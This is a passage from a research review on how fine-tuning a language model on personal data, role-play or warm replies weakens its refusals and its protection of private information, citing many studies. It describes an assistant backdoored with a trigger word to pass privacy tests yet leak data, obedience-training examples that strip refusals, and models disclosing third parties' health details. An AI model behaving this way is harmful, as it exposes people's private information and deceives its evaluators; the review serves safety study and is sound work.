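The drop in refusals depended heavily on the character. After ordinary training, the model playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one playing Gaston refused 44.7%. The Hawking model refused 88.9%, and the model playing Queen Catherine, a shrewd but compassionate ruler, refused 94.0%. Before training, all three base models had refused between 91% and almost 100% of requests on each of the study's three main test sets. The refusal rate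 therefore fell by at most about 11 percentage points for Hawking and at most 6 for Queen Catherine.

The judge checked only whether the model explicitly rejected the request, so a lower refusal rate here does not always mean more harmful help. When the researchers asked what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink, one Gaston model's answer was a boast that no one drinks like Gaston. That answer is in poor taste but gives no useful help. The model before fine-tuning didn't refuse either, and its answer warned that bleach can be fatal.

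The study also had no control model trained on the same instructions answered in a plain assistant's voice, so some of the average loss may come from the general instructions in the data. Training on Alpaca, which involves no character, also weakened refusals in the models that Cao and colleagues tested.

The differences between characters are better evidence that the voice matters, since every model went through the same kind of training. Even these differences may partly reflect what villains talk about. The researchers read the Gaston examples that SaRFT had marked as risky and found them more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest. Playing villains and safety also conflict in the other direction, since *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes models worse at playing villains. Ordinary personal writing, such as someone's emails to a plumber, creates little conflict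 of this kind.

### How SaRFT works

SaRFT (Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning) finds the training examples that seem to pull the model towards unsafe behaviour and limits how much the model's predictions on them can change. It adds no refusals to the training data.

1. Give the original model a prompt with the character's name and profile, and record the probability it assigns to each training answer. Call this p_role.
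2. Add instructions to be disrespectful and dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits, then record the probability again. Call this p_unsafe.
3. Mark an example as risky if p_unsafe is greater than p_role.
4. Train on all the examples, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the risky ones.

The published method divides both probabilities by the one the model gives without any prompt and takes logarithms, but this doesn't change which is larger. The training loss is

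total loss = ordinary loss + λ × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's. SaRFT calculates it only on the risky examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The method marked about 40% of the examples for Krueger and 41% for Gaston, but only 20% for Hawking. With LoRA, SaRFT kept refusals within about 1 point of their original level on AdvBench. The models still kept 80% to 86% of the improvement in role-play scores that ordinary LoRA training produced.

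Choosing the right examples seems to matter less than having the penalty. When all of Llama-3-8B's weights were trained, the average refusal rate across three test sets was 73.0% after ordinary training and 87.1% after SaRFT. Applying the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen examples gave 82.9%, about 70% of the gain. This is useful for personal data because random selection doesn't require a description of the character. However, Zhao and colleagues set λ separately for each character and model, which would be hard for someone fine-tuning at home who never tests refusals.

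### Training for warmth

A model can also change its tone while remaining an AI assistant. Cheung and Yang tested this in their second experiment, using conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4o rewrote the conversations into three versions: one with warmer assistant replies, one with blunter and more sceptical user messages, and one with blunt user messages and warm, calming replies. Each version had just over 3,000 examples, and the researchers trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on them for five passes. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

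| Model | Before training | Warm replies | Blunt users | Blunt users and warm, calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0 | 51.7 | 18.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 32.3 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 56.3 | 22.3 | 27.7 |

In this experiment, training for warmth weakened safety in only two of the four models and made the other two refuse more. Cheung and Yang nonetheless conclude that such training weakens safety. Llama's result is weak evidence about loss of refusals, because that model refused almost nothing before the training.

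Making the users blunter reduced the failures in every model, but it made Qwen and Mistral colder, which defeats the purpose of the training. The combined version kept the warmth and had fewer failures than warm replies alone in all four models, but after correction for the four comparisons, only the difference in Llama was statistically significant. SmolLM3 and Qwen still refused slightly less than before training.

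The remedy did somewhat better on conversations about mental health. In Qwen, the failure rate was 51% before training, 74% after training on 1,000 warm examples and 66% with the combined version. In SmolLM3, the corresponding rates were 39%, 25% and 8%.

Scoring refusals by stock phrases is especially unreliable here, because a warm model might write "I'm sorry" to express sympathy, then help, and still be counted as refusing. One model trained on the combined version answered a request for torture instructions by apologising and saying it wasn't sure what the user meant. That answer is safe, but it doesn't clearly show the model recognising harm and declining.

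Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found no comparable loss of refusals in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They trained five models, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to GPT-4o, on conversations from the same source, after GPT-4o had made the replies warmer. The warm models refused AdvBench requests at about the same rate as the originals, as judged by GPT-4o.

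The training data may explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals, which made up about a sixth of the conversations they sampled, because leaving them out might have taught the models to stop refusing. They also trained the open models more gently, using rank-8 adapters, two passes over the data and one twentieth of Cheung and Yang's learning rate. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which preserved the refusals.

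### Name, tone and agreement

Training a model to imitate someone can change its name and tone and make it agree with the user more often. The experiments combine these changes in different ways.

| Training | New name | New tone | More agreement | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-shifting examples, Qi and colleagues | Yes | Slight | Yes, explicit obedience | Almost all lost |
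| Role-play with LoRA, Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Depends on the character | Down 9 to 14 points |
| Warmth, Cheung and Yang | No | Yes | Not measured separately | Weaker in two models, stronger in two |
| Warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, with false beliefs | Little change |

Qi and colleagues wrote identity-shifting examples in which the model was named AOA, for "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and promised never to judge whether an instruction was appropriate. Because the examples combine a new name with this promise, they can't be used to measure the effect of a new name alone. A model fine-tuned on a person's emails might learn to sign with that person's name without learning any such promise.

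Other evidence suggests that giving a model a new identity affects its refusals, though the direction varies. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) assigned personas through the prompt, without training. At first, models with a persona followed more harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. As the conversation went on, their refusals of harmful requests moved back towards normal, but in conversations centred on the persona they refused harmless requests even more often. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) instead trains a safety-minded role into a model as a defence.

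Language about identity also seems unnecessary for strengthening refusals. In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) trained LoRA adapters for three models on 100 refusals and 30 harmless answers. One version presented refusing as part of who the model was, and another made similar commitments without identity language. Across the three models, the average refusal rate was 56.0% before training, 62.7% with identity language and 75.1% without it. The answers without identity language were also more direct, which may explain the difference.

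The effect of tone may depend on how closely the harmful request resembles the training data. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless requests, which asked for lists in one version and poems in another. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply when they asked for the same style as the training data. By analogy, a model with an adapter trained on requests for emails might be most likely to comply when someone asks for a harmful email, such as one meant to trick a pensioner out of money. Testing the model only with plain questions could miss this.

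Of the three, agreement has the strongest evidence. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 97% to 2% by pushing its internal states towards a compliant persona, though more than half of the answers were incoherent. This shift in internal states was almost unrelated to the internal direction that represents the default assistant, so a model may become more compliant without taking on a new identity.

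Agreeing with what a user believes is also different from helping with a harmful request. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief, yet they refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers trained three of the models on direct, neutral replies instead, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. They did not report how often these colder models refused, which would have been useful because many work emails are closer in style to the neutral replies than to the warm ones.

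### From fictional characters to email writers

Writers give fictional characters vivid traits, and most people's emails are much less distinctive. The average effect of imitating a real person may therefore be smaller than the average across the 95 characters, and closer to the result for Hawking or Queen Catherine. The effect could still vary widely between people, because some write abrasively and others agree to almost everything. Both expectations are inferences from role-play data. Training on the emails could also weaken refusals for reasons unrelated to voice, such as their short openings.

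One way to test this would be to train two adapters for each person, one on their real emails and one on the same emails rewritten by a language model in a neutral voice. The content and number of examples would be the same, so the difference in refusals would estimate the effect of the voice. Repeating this for a few dozen people would show the average effect and how much it varies.

Each adapter would need several training runs, because chance alone can look like a difference between people. In 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset that Cao and colleagues tested, three runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed about whether refusals had weakened by at least 10 points. If a study averages k runs per person, it can estimate the real variation in refusal rates between people as

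variance between people = variance of the averages − (variance between runs / k)

Suppose each person has three runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points between runs for the same person and 6 points between people's averages. The real standard deviation between people is then about √(36 − 25/3), or 5.3 points. With only one run each, the measured standard deviation would be about 7.3 points, and people would seem to differ more than they do.

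## Weaker protection of private information after training on personal correspondence

An email archive contains many facts about other people, and an assistant trained on it has to determine when to withhold them.

Suppose Ruth Adler, the invented archive owner from earlier, wrote to her sister, "It turns out Tom has epilepsy, so he can't drive us on Saturday." An assistant trained on Ruth's emails could expose her friend Tom's diagnosis in three ways.

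| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeating memorised training text | Someone types "It turns out Tom has", and the model completes the sentence as Ruth did |
| Answering a request it should decline | A stranger asks what illness Tom has, and the model answers |
| Volunteering a fact in the wrong setting | Ruth asks for a note telling the tennis club that Tom will miss a match, and the draft mentions epilepsy |

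When a model answers a stranger or drafts a note, the diagnosis may come from text it memorised in training or from an email it has just looked up. If Ruth deleted the diagnosis from the training data, the model could not repeat it from memory, but an assistant with access to her inbox could still find it and pass it on.

The note to the tennis club violates contextual privacy, which means sharing information only where the social setting makes it appropriate. That depends on whom the information concerns, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms people share it. It may be fine to tell Ruth's sister about the epilepsy, but not the club. A rule against ever mentioning health would not work, because Ruth might ask the assistant to explain to her sister why Tom can't drive.

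### Assistants trained to use information without asking

In January 2026, Goel and colleagues showed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken contextual privacy. For their main experiment, they had GPT-4o-mini write 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with a proactive and a cautious answer. The proactive answer uses any information the assistant can reach, while the cautious answer uses only what the user has supplied, or asks before looking elsewhere. For example, when a user asks about their last appointment, both answers give the doctor, date and time, but the proactive one adds that the user had been discussing back pain and that the assistant has found some articles about it.

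The researchers trained six models on the proactive answers and, separately, on the cautious ones. Five were OpenAI models, and the sixth was Llama-3-8B with a LoRA adapter. The researchers tested the models on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an assistant has read someone's notes, calendar or messages and is about to send something. In one scenario, a bank manager asks the assistant to send his son some tips on saving for a school project, and the notes it finds contain a customer's balance. The model has to answer yes or no to whether including the balance is acceptable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

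| Model | Before training | After proactive answers | After cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1 | 5.6 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5 | 50.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 11.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2 | 1.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4 | 24.6 | 62.0 |

Goel and colleagues report most of their results as relative changes:

relative change = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / accuracy before

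For GPT-4o-mini, the relative change is (1.56 − 84.18) / 84.18, or −98.1%. The paper reports an average loss of 70.2% after proactive training and a loss of under 1.5% after cautious training. The second figure does not match the paper's scores, which imply losses of 14% to 17% in GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. Proactive training caused much larger losses in the same three models, at 47%, 88% and 66%.

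The yes-or-no format makes the largest losses hard to interpret. A model that guessed would get about half the answers right, so a score of 1.6% means that GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "yes". The test can't show whether the model lost the ability to recognize private information or learned to approve any use of information it was asked about.

The proactive answers also differed from ordinary data because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write "degraded" answers that used information from other settings without permission. Goel and colleagues argue that such use is acceptable for a personal assistant and that the data contain no explicit privacy violations. Even so, the experiment resembles the one in which Qi and colleagues wrote obedience examples to break refusals, and its percentages are just as unreliable for predicting the effect of training on someone's emails.

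A second benchmark, CIMemories, tests what a model writes. The model receives a stored profile of an invented user, with around 100 facts about their health, money, legal affairs and relationships, and has to write a message such as a loan application or an email to a landlord. GPT-5-nano judged whether the message revealed anything that didn't belong in it. On 100 of these scenarios, the proactive models' accuracy fell by 15% on average.

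In one of them, the user wanted to ask a team leader for a different project, and the user's profile listed the suspension of a professional licence. The original GPT-4.1 referred vaguely to changes in the user's work schedule. After proactive training, it mentioned reduced hours, recent performance in a certification and "the licensing situation". Most of GPT-4.1's leaks (74%) were less dramatic and mainly involved stored identifiers, such as a home address that the task did not need. In the other 26%, the model told a suitable recipient too much about medical or legal matters, as in the note about Tom.

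The 15% loss is probably a better guide than the 70% figure to how much more an assistant would overshare in its drafts, because it comes from written messages. But it depends on an automated judge, and Goel and colleagues say only that the judge agreed with human labellers in the majority of cases. The two labellers, who rated 30 of the responses, agreed with each other on 93% of them.

### Emotional conversations and irrelevant personal details

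In the same study, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on several datasets not designed to cross boundaries, making one pass over 3,000 examples from each. The table shows the relative change in PrivacyLens accuracy.

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations (EmpatheticDialogues) | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with demographic details added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
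| The same, with demographic and financial details added | −28.5% | −24.2% |
| Customer support (TweetSumm) | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Training on GSM8K, the school maths problems, did no measurable harm. If GPT-4o-mini started from the 84.2% in the earlier table, a relative loss of 24.3% would leave it at about 64%. It would then wrongly approve a disclosure in more than one in three scenarios, up from about one in six before training.

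The added details were invented profiles with no bearing on the conversation. In one example, a chat about a failed diet followed a paragraph about a 67-year-old nurse in Milwaukee that included his salary and paid-off mortgage. The assistant's replies never used the profile. Goel and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to such details teaches a model to treat private information as available by default. The evidence for this is modest. The details increased the loss by less than 4 points in GPT-4.1-mini, and in GPT-4o-mini the profiles with financial information did less damage than those without it.

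The result for code is harder to explain, since the programs contained no personal information. The researchers had added instructions that print or log the values of variables, and they suspect that training on these instructions made the models disclose more in social situations too. They report no result for the same code without those instructions, so training on code in general might have had the same effect.

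The emotional conversations are probably the most relevant of these datasets to someone's email archive, at least if the archive includes letters to friends. The comparison is loose, because EmpatheticDialogues trains a model to write a sympathetic listener's replies, whereas Ruth's emails would also train it to write about her own troubles. Nobody appears to have run PrivacyLens or CIMemories on an adapter trained on one person's correspondence.

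### What happens inside the model

Goel and colleagues looked for the cause in a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on the proactive answers. At each layer, they converted the hidden state into probabilities for the two possible answers, withholding the information or sharing it, and averaged the difference over 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. In the original model, the two answers were about equally likely in the early layers, but withholding was much more likely near the output. In the fine-tuned model, they remained about equally likely through most of the layers, and sharing was more likely at the end.

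They also calculated a privacy direction for each layer:

v = mean hidden state for protective answers − mean hidden state for leaking answers

They compared the privacy direction before and after training by cosine similarity. It drifted sharply from about layer 25 onwards, and in the final layer the similarity was −0.75, so the direction had largely reversed. An equivalent direction for commonsense questions hardly moved in any layer.

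The researchers conclude that training overwrote the model's privacy norms, but their evidence supports a weaker claim, because a reversal in the final layer is expected in a model whose answers have reversed. Without a privacy test like Cao and colleagues' frozen probes for harmfulness, it is unclear whether the fine-tuned model can still tell appropriate disclosures from inappropriate ones.

Another of Goel and colleagues' experiments suggests that the distinction can survive. They trained four models on a mixture in which proactive answers appeared only after a trigger word and cautious ones appeared everywhere else. The models protected information normally without the trigger and leaked more with it, although the cautious examples may have helped to preserve the normal protection. A malicious supplier could use the same method to sell an assistant that passes privacy tests but leaks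 information when given the trigger word.

When the researchers put 32, 64, 128 or 256 proactive answers in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, they found no statistically significant loss on either benchmark. They take this as evidence that the damage comes from changes to the weights. The comparison is not quite equal, because the training sets had 3,000 examples. Still, the result suggests that Ruth could convey her style by putting sample emails in the prompt, with less risk to contextual privacy than fine-tuning on them. Prompts have other risks, since harmless stored memories made harmful requests more successful in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*.

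### Removing the worst examples and adding cautious ones

The privacy direction also gives a way to find damaging training examples. Goel and colleagues scored each example by

sᵢ = ⟨hᵢ, v⟩

where hᵢ is the hidden state for example i. A strongly negative score means that the example pushes the model away from protective answers. A conversation about feeling claustrophobic on a crowded train, in which the assistant replies that it likes its personal space too, scored −4.4. A support exchange about missing icons on a watch scored −0.7. In general, the worst examples had people describing their feelings or experiences at length and an assistant that joined in, while brisk, practical exchanges scored better even when they contained personal facts.

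Removing the worst 10% of the emotional conversations reduced the loss on PrivacyLens from 24.3% to 14.9% in GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% in GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI does not give customers access to its models' hidden states, so the scores presumably came from Llama, which would mean one model's ranking is useful for another. The researchers don't report results for removing a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right examples.

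This remedy has a drawback for personal data because the emails most likely to score badly are the intimate ones, and those may be the emails Ruth wants the assistant to learn her voice from.

Mixing in cautious answers helped less. With GPT-4o-mini, the loss was 98.1% after training on proactive answers alone, 92.6% when they made up 90% of the data, 82.0% at 75%, and 65.0% at 50%, so even an equal mix left most of the damage. A smaller share of cautious answers might be enough for milder data such as emotional conversations, but Goel and colleagues did not test this.

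### Privacy and refusals can change separately

The models trained on emotional and support conversations hardly changed on AgentHarm, the test of openly malicious agent tasks, and their scores on commonsense questions stayed level or improved. A developer who ran only those two tests would have approved the models. Goel and colleagues call a change privacy collapse only if inappropriate disclosures rise while general ability and safety stay roughly the same. But they ran the comparison only on these milder models, so it is unknown how the proactive answers affect responses to harmful requests.

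A plausible reason for the separation is that protecting private information requires the model to judge each detail it includes, and a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests would not help with that. The model should refuse a request for a bomb recipe because the request is harmful on its face, but when asked for a harmless note to the tennis club, it should write the note and leave out the epilepsy.

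Other studies found different combinations. In Choudhari and Singh's study of booking-support messages, refusals and privacy deteriorated together.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, found something closer to the reverse of Goel and colleagues' result. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models on maths and programming. To test privacy, they put details such as names and social security numbers into a conversation and then asked the model to reproduce them, a request it should decline. Fine-tuning increased disclosure in some cases and reduced it in others.

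Moral judgement got much worse after fine-tuning when prompts included instructions designed to override the model's ethics. The researchers described immoral acts, added these instructions, and asked whether each act was wrong. The base version of Llama-2-7B labelled 10.2% of the acts "not wrong" before maths training and 91.8% after it. Several fine-tuned chat versions also exceeded 90%. This test measures how a model classifies acts, not whether it refuses requests, so it does not contradict the finding that maths training usually leaves refusals unchanged. But it is another example of one aspect of safety getting worse without a matching change in privacy.

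These studies used different models, datasets and tests, and any of these could explain the different combinations of results. We would learn more by testing the same adapters on both privacy and harmful requests. Until someone does so for personal data, a good score on either test is not evidence of safe behavior on the other, so an adapter that refuses to help with a crime may still reveal Tom's diagnosis.

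### How much an adapter memorises

Before most of this work was published, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) warned in *The Janus Interface* that fine-tuning can bring back personal information from a model's original training data that the model had seemed to forget. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) examines the same risk using names and email addresses from the Enron archive. The more pressing question for Ruth is how much of her own training data the adapter keeps.

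Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this in bits. They hid random numbers in records about invented people, trained a rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on them, and calculated

stored bits = max(0, log₂ N + log₂ p)

where N is the number of values the secret could have and p is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the right one. A model that can only guess has p = 1/N and has stored nothing. An eight-digit number has about 90 million possible values, or 26.4 bits.

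When such a number appeared once in the training data, the adapter stored 4.5 of its 26.4 bits on average after three passes. The model would assign a number at exactly that average a probability of about one in 4 million, which is better than a blind guess but too low to help someone trying to extract it. When the number appeared 16 times, the adapter stored 23.8 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in six. Shorter secrets needed fewer repetitions. For two-digit codes that appeared four times, the adapter stored 5.4 of the 6.6 bits.

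By this measure, a phone number in Ruth's email signature is at much greater risk than one she typed once. An adapter might learn Tom's diagnosis from a few mentions, as with the two-digit codes, because there are far fewer common illnesses than eight-digit numbers. This is inferred, since the experiment used only random numbers. The measure also shows what an adapter stores, which may differ from what a particular person could extract.

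An adapter can have more than enough capacity to memorise one person's emails. Tan, Du and Feng estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a seven-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits. The 133 training emails from one *Panza* donor come to about 13,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the emails contain at most about 221,000 bits, or 0.3% of that capacity.

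In practice, adapters seem to memorise much less than they could. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-2 and Llama 3 models and found that models trained with LoRA copied almost no training text and still performed well on their tasks. This is reassuring for per-user adapters, but a model that doesn't copy whole passages can still have learned a private fact, such as that Tom has epilepsy.

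In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) measured links of this kind between a person's name and a private detail. They gave invented people email addresses, home cities and dates of birth, put these details into medical and legal conversations, and fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on them. The table shows how often someone who knew only a person's name found the correct detail among 50 candidates recovered from the model trained on the medical conversations.

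| Detail | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 7.9% | 15.9% |
| City | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| Date of birth | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The scores before training come from guesswork, because many email addresses contain the owner's name and some cities are common answers. Only the increase is due to the training data. Gemini-2.5-Flash, fine-tuned through Google's service, showed a similar rise for email addresses, from 5.5% to 13.2%. Among the Qwen models tested, the largest showed the greatest overall increase.

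These rates are low, and 50 candidates is a lot for a date or an address. But whoever was asking didn't know the people in the experiment. Someone who knows Tom could rule out most candidates, and even an inexact diagnosis can do harm.

### Correspondents who never agreed to the training

Ruth can decide what to risk about her own life, but Tom and her sister appear in the same emails, and nobody asked their permission. If the adapter stays on Ruth's computer and only she reads its output, memorised text reveals nothing she couldn't find in her inbox. Tom and her sister are at risk if the assistant writes to other people on her behalf, or if she shares the adapter file.

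An adapter usually learns to write Ruth's replies and only reads the messages she received, so her correspondents' messages may seem safer than her own. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reveal names that appeared only in their training inputs. They fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. The summaries included the patients' names, but the plans did not. They then gave each model the text before a name, plus the name's first letter, and counted how often it completed the name correctly.

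| Model | Correct completions before → after training | Different names before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25 → 91 | 15 → 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40 → 57 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 → 48 | 41 → 29 |

Training made the two smaller models complete names correctly more often, although the 1B model produced no more distinct names than before. The 8B model completed names correctly less often after training. When the first letter wasn't given as a hint, the counts hardly rose for any of the three models. So memorisation from the input can happen, but the results don't show that it usually does.

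How often a name appeared in the training data explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the smallest model produced it, whereas repetition mattered a great deal for the planted numbers. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more than frequency. If they are right, Ruth could not assume that an occasional correspondent is safe because the data mentions them only once.

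Replacing names and other details with placeholders before training would protect correspondents better but make the assistant somewhat less useful. It might, for example, address Marek as "PERSON". Furukawa and Oprea tried this with a widely used tool, which left nearly half of the locations in place and labeled some medication quantities as dates of birth. A model trained on the cleaned medical data gave a usable answer in only 64% of the exchanges that needed personal details. In the rest, it inserted placeholders even though the user had supplied the information.

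A similar problem has come up in the law on email scanning. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes a case in which Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages for marketing. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a lot about Carol, who has not agreed to the analysis. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, recommended a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data the messages contain.

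That recommendation concerned a company and a proposed regulation, so it does not settle what Ruth may do on her own computer. The ethical problem is the same, and training makes it harder in one respect, because deleting an email at Tom's request does not remove what the adapter has already learned from it. Ruth would have to train a new adapter without the email, and Tom would have to know that the old one existed before he could ask her to.

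## How the loss depends on data size, training length, rank and domain

The number of examples, the length of training, the size of each training step and the size of the adapter could each affect how many refusals remain after fine-tuning. Few experiments have varied one of these while holding the others fixed, partly because changing one often changes another. For instance, doubling the number of examples also doubles the number of training steps unless the trainer makes fewer passes over the data.

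### Number of examples

Guo and colleagues trained models on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples for five passes, either updating all the weights or using rank-32 LoRA adapters. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over two runs.

| Model and method | Before training | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
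| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 |

With LoRA, training on 100 examples didn't weaken either model's refusals. Training on 5,000 weakened Llama's a lot and Qwen's very little. The Llama result could come from the extra examples, the extra training steps or both, because the number of steps grew with the amount of data. At 32 examples per step, five passes take about 20 steps for the small set and 785 for the large one.

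When Guo and colleagues updated all the weights, 5,000 examples did slightly less damage to Llama's refusals than 100, probably because the model had lost much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a four-choice test of broad knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that has lost so much ability may also be worse at giving harmful answers. The LoRA version still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples, so its refusals weakened with little visible damage to its knowledge.

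Extra safety training beforehand did not reliably help. Guo and colleagues also first trained a version of Llama on 256 additional refusals, which reduced its unsafe answers to 0%. After LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, this version gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of the requests. After training on 5,000 examples, the rate was 58.8%. Both rates were higher than the ordinary model's.

The damage from 100 examples also varies between models when fine-tuning changes all the weights. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples barely changed its average harm score, which went from 1.18 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. Therefore, no particular number of examples is safe for every model and method.

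### Number of training steps

Cao and colleagues measured harmful compliance during training and at the end, in one run for each combination of model and dataset. Refusals had weakened by the end in 22 of these 40 runs. The table shows the median rise in harmful compliance in those 22.

| Step | Examples seen | Share of the total learning rate used | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
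| 25 | 200 | about 22% | 9 points |
| 50 | 400 | about 45% | 18 points |
| 100 | 800 | about 81% | 20 points |
| 200 | 1,600 | 100% | 22 points |

The third column matters because the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was not constant. It rose briefly at the start and then declined along a cosine curve to almost nothing. The smaller later steps could make the damage appear to level off even if every unit of movement did equal harm. But harmful compliance rose by only 4 more points after step 50, when more than half of the total learning rate was still to come, so most of the damage does seem to happen early.

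In the other 18 runs, which used mostly maths and medical questions, the median rise was zero at every checkpoint. Longer training within this range did not make those models harmful.

These runs used each example only once, so they can't separate the effect of longer training from that of more data. Qi and colleagues separated the two by making more passes over Alpaca without changing other settings, and harmful compliance did not necessarily rise further. They suggest that a model that overfits its training data also becomes worse at writing harmful answers.

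The number of passes mattered more with the ten obedience examples, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which complied with 7.3% of harmful requests after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama-2-7b-Chat already complied with 54.2% after three passes, then 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four Llama and Qwen chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets. They trained for five passes over the data and tested every checkpoint with 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before training, and only the smallest model was less safe on average.

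This recovery doesn't necessarily mean that longer training restores refusals, because the judge in this experiment looked for harmful content, not refusals. On Alpaca, the researchers also used a second judge that checked whether the model had complied. Between the first and fifth pass, the smallest model's compliance rose overall, while the first judge rated its responses as less harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say the reason for the recovery is not yet clear.

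### Learning rate and batch size

The official recipe for Llama-2 used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128 examples. Qi and colleagues also trained the model on Alpaca at 0.00005 with batches of 16, 32 and 64. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the model comply with more harmful requests, possibly because the updates were larger and less stable.

The batch-size result is hard to interpret because the models made one pass over the data, so cutting the batch from 128 examples to 16 also multiplied the number of steps by eight. Part of the damage may come from the extra steps. The finding still matters for personal training, since people training on devices with little memory use small batches, and the iPhone study processed one example at a time.

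Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimisation choices, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. If they are right, many people could avoid much of the damage by choosing better settings. But the best settings for refusals may not be the best ones for the task. *DataRx* (2026), a study of task-specific fine-tuning, found that models trained at a higher learning rate were more accurate on most tasks. Someone who picks the learning rate that produces the most convincing emails might therefore pick one that is riskier for refusals.

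*DataRx* also suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the danger of task-style data because they used cautious learning rates and models with stronger initial safety. This can't fully explain the earlier results. Cao and colleagues trained their adapters at 0.0002, which is not a cautious rate, and school maths still left refusals almost unchanged in most of their models. Taraghi and colleagues found no consistent difference in safety when they tried a much higher rate. The effect of the learning rate probably depends on the data and the model, and nobody has yet measured it across a range of both.

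### Updating all the weights or training an adapter

Cao and colleagues trained two models in both ways on the same three instruction-style datasets, always for 200 steps with eight examples per step. The table shows the median harmful compliance over three runs, in percent.

| Model and method | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 47.2 | 44.1 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 81.2 | 68.8 | 78.8 |
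| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 25.7 | 27.8 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights | 44.4 | 49.3 | 61.1 |

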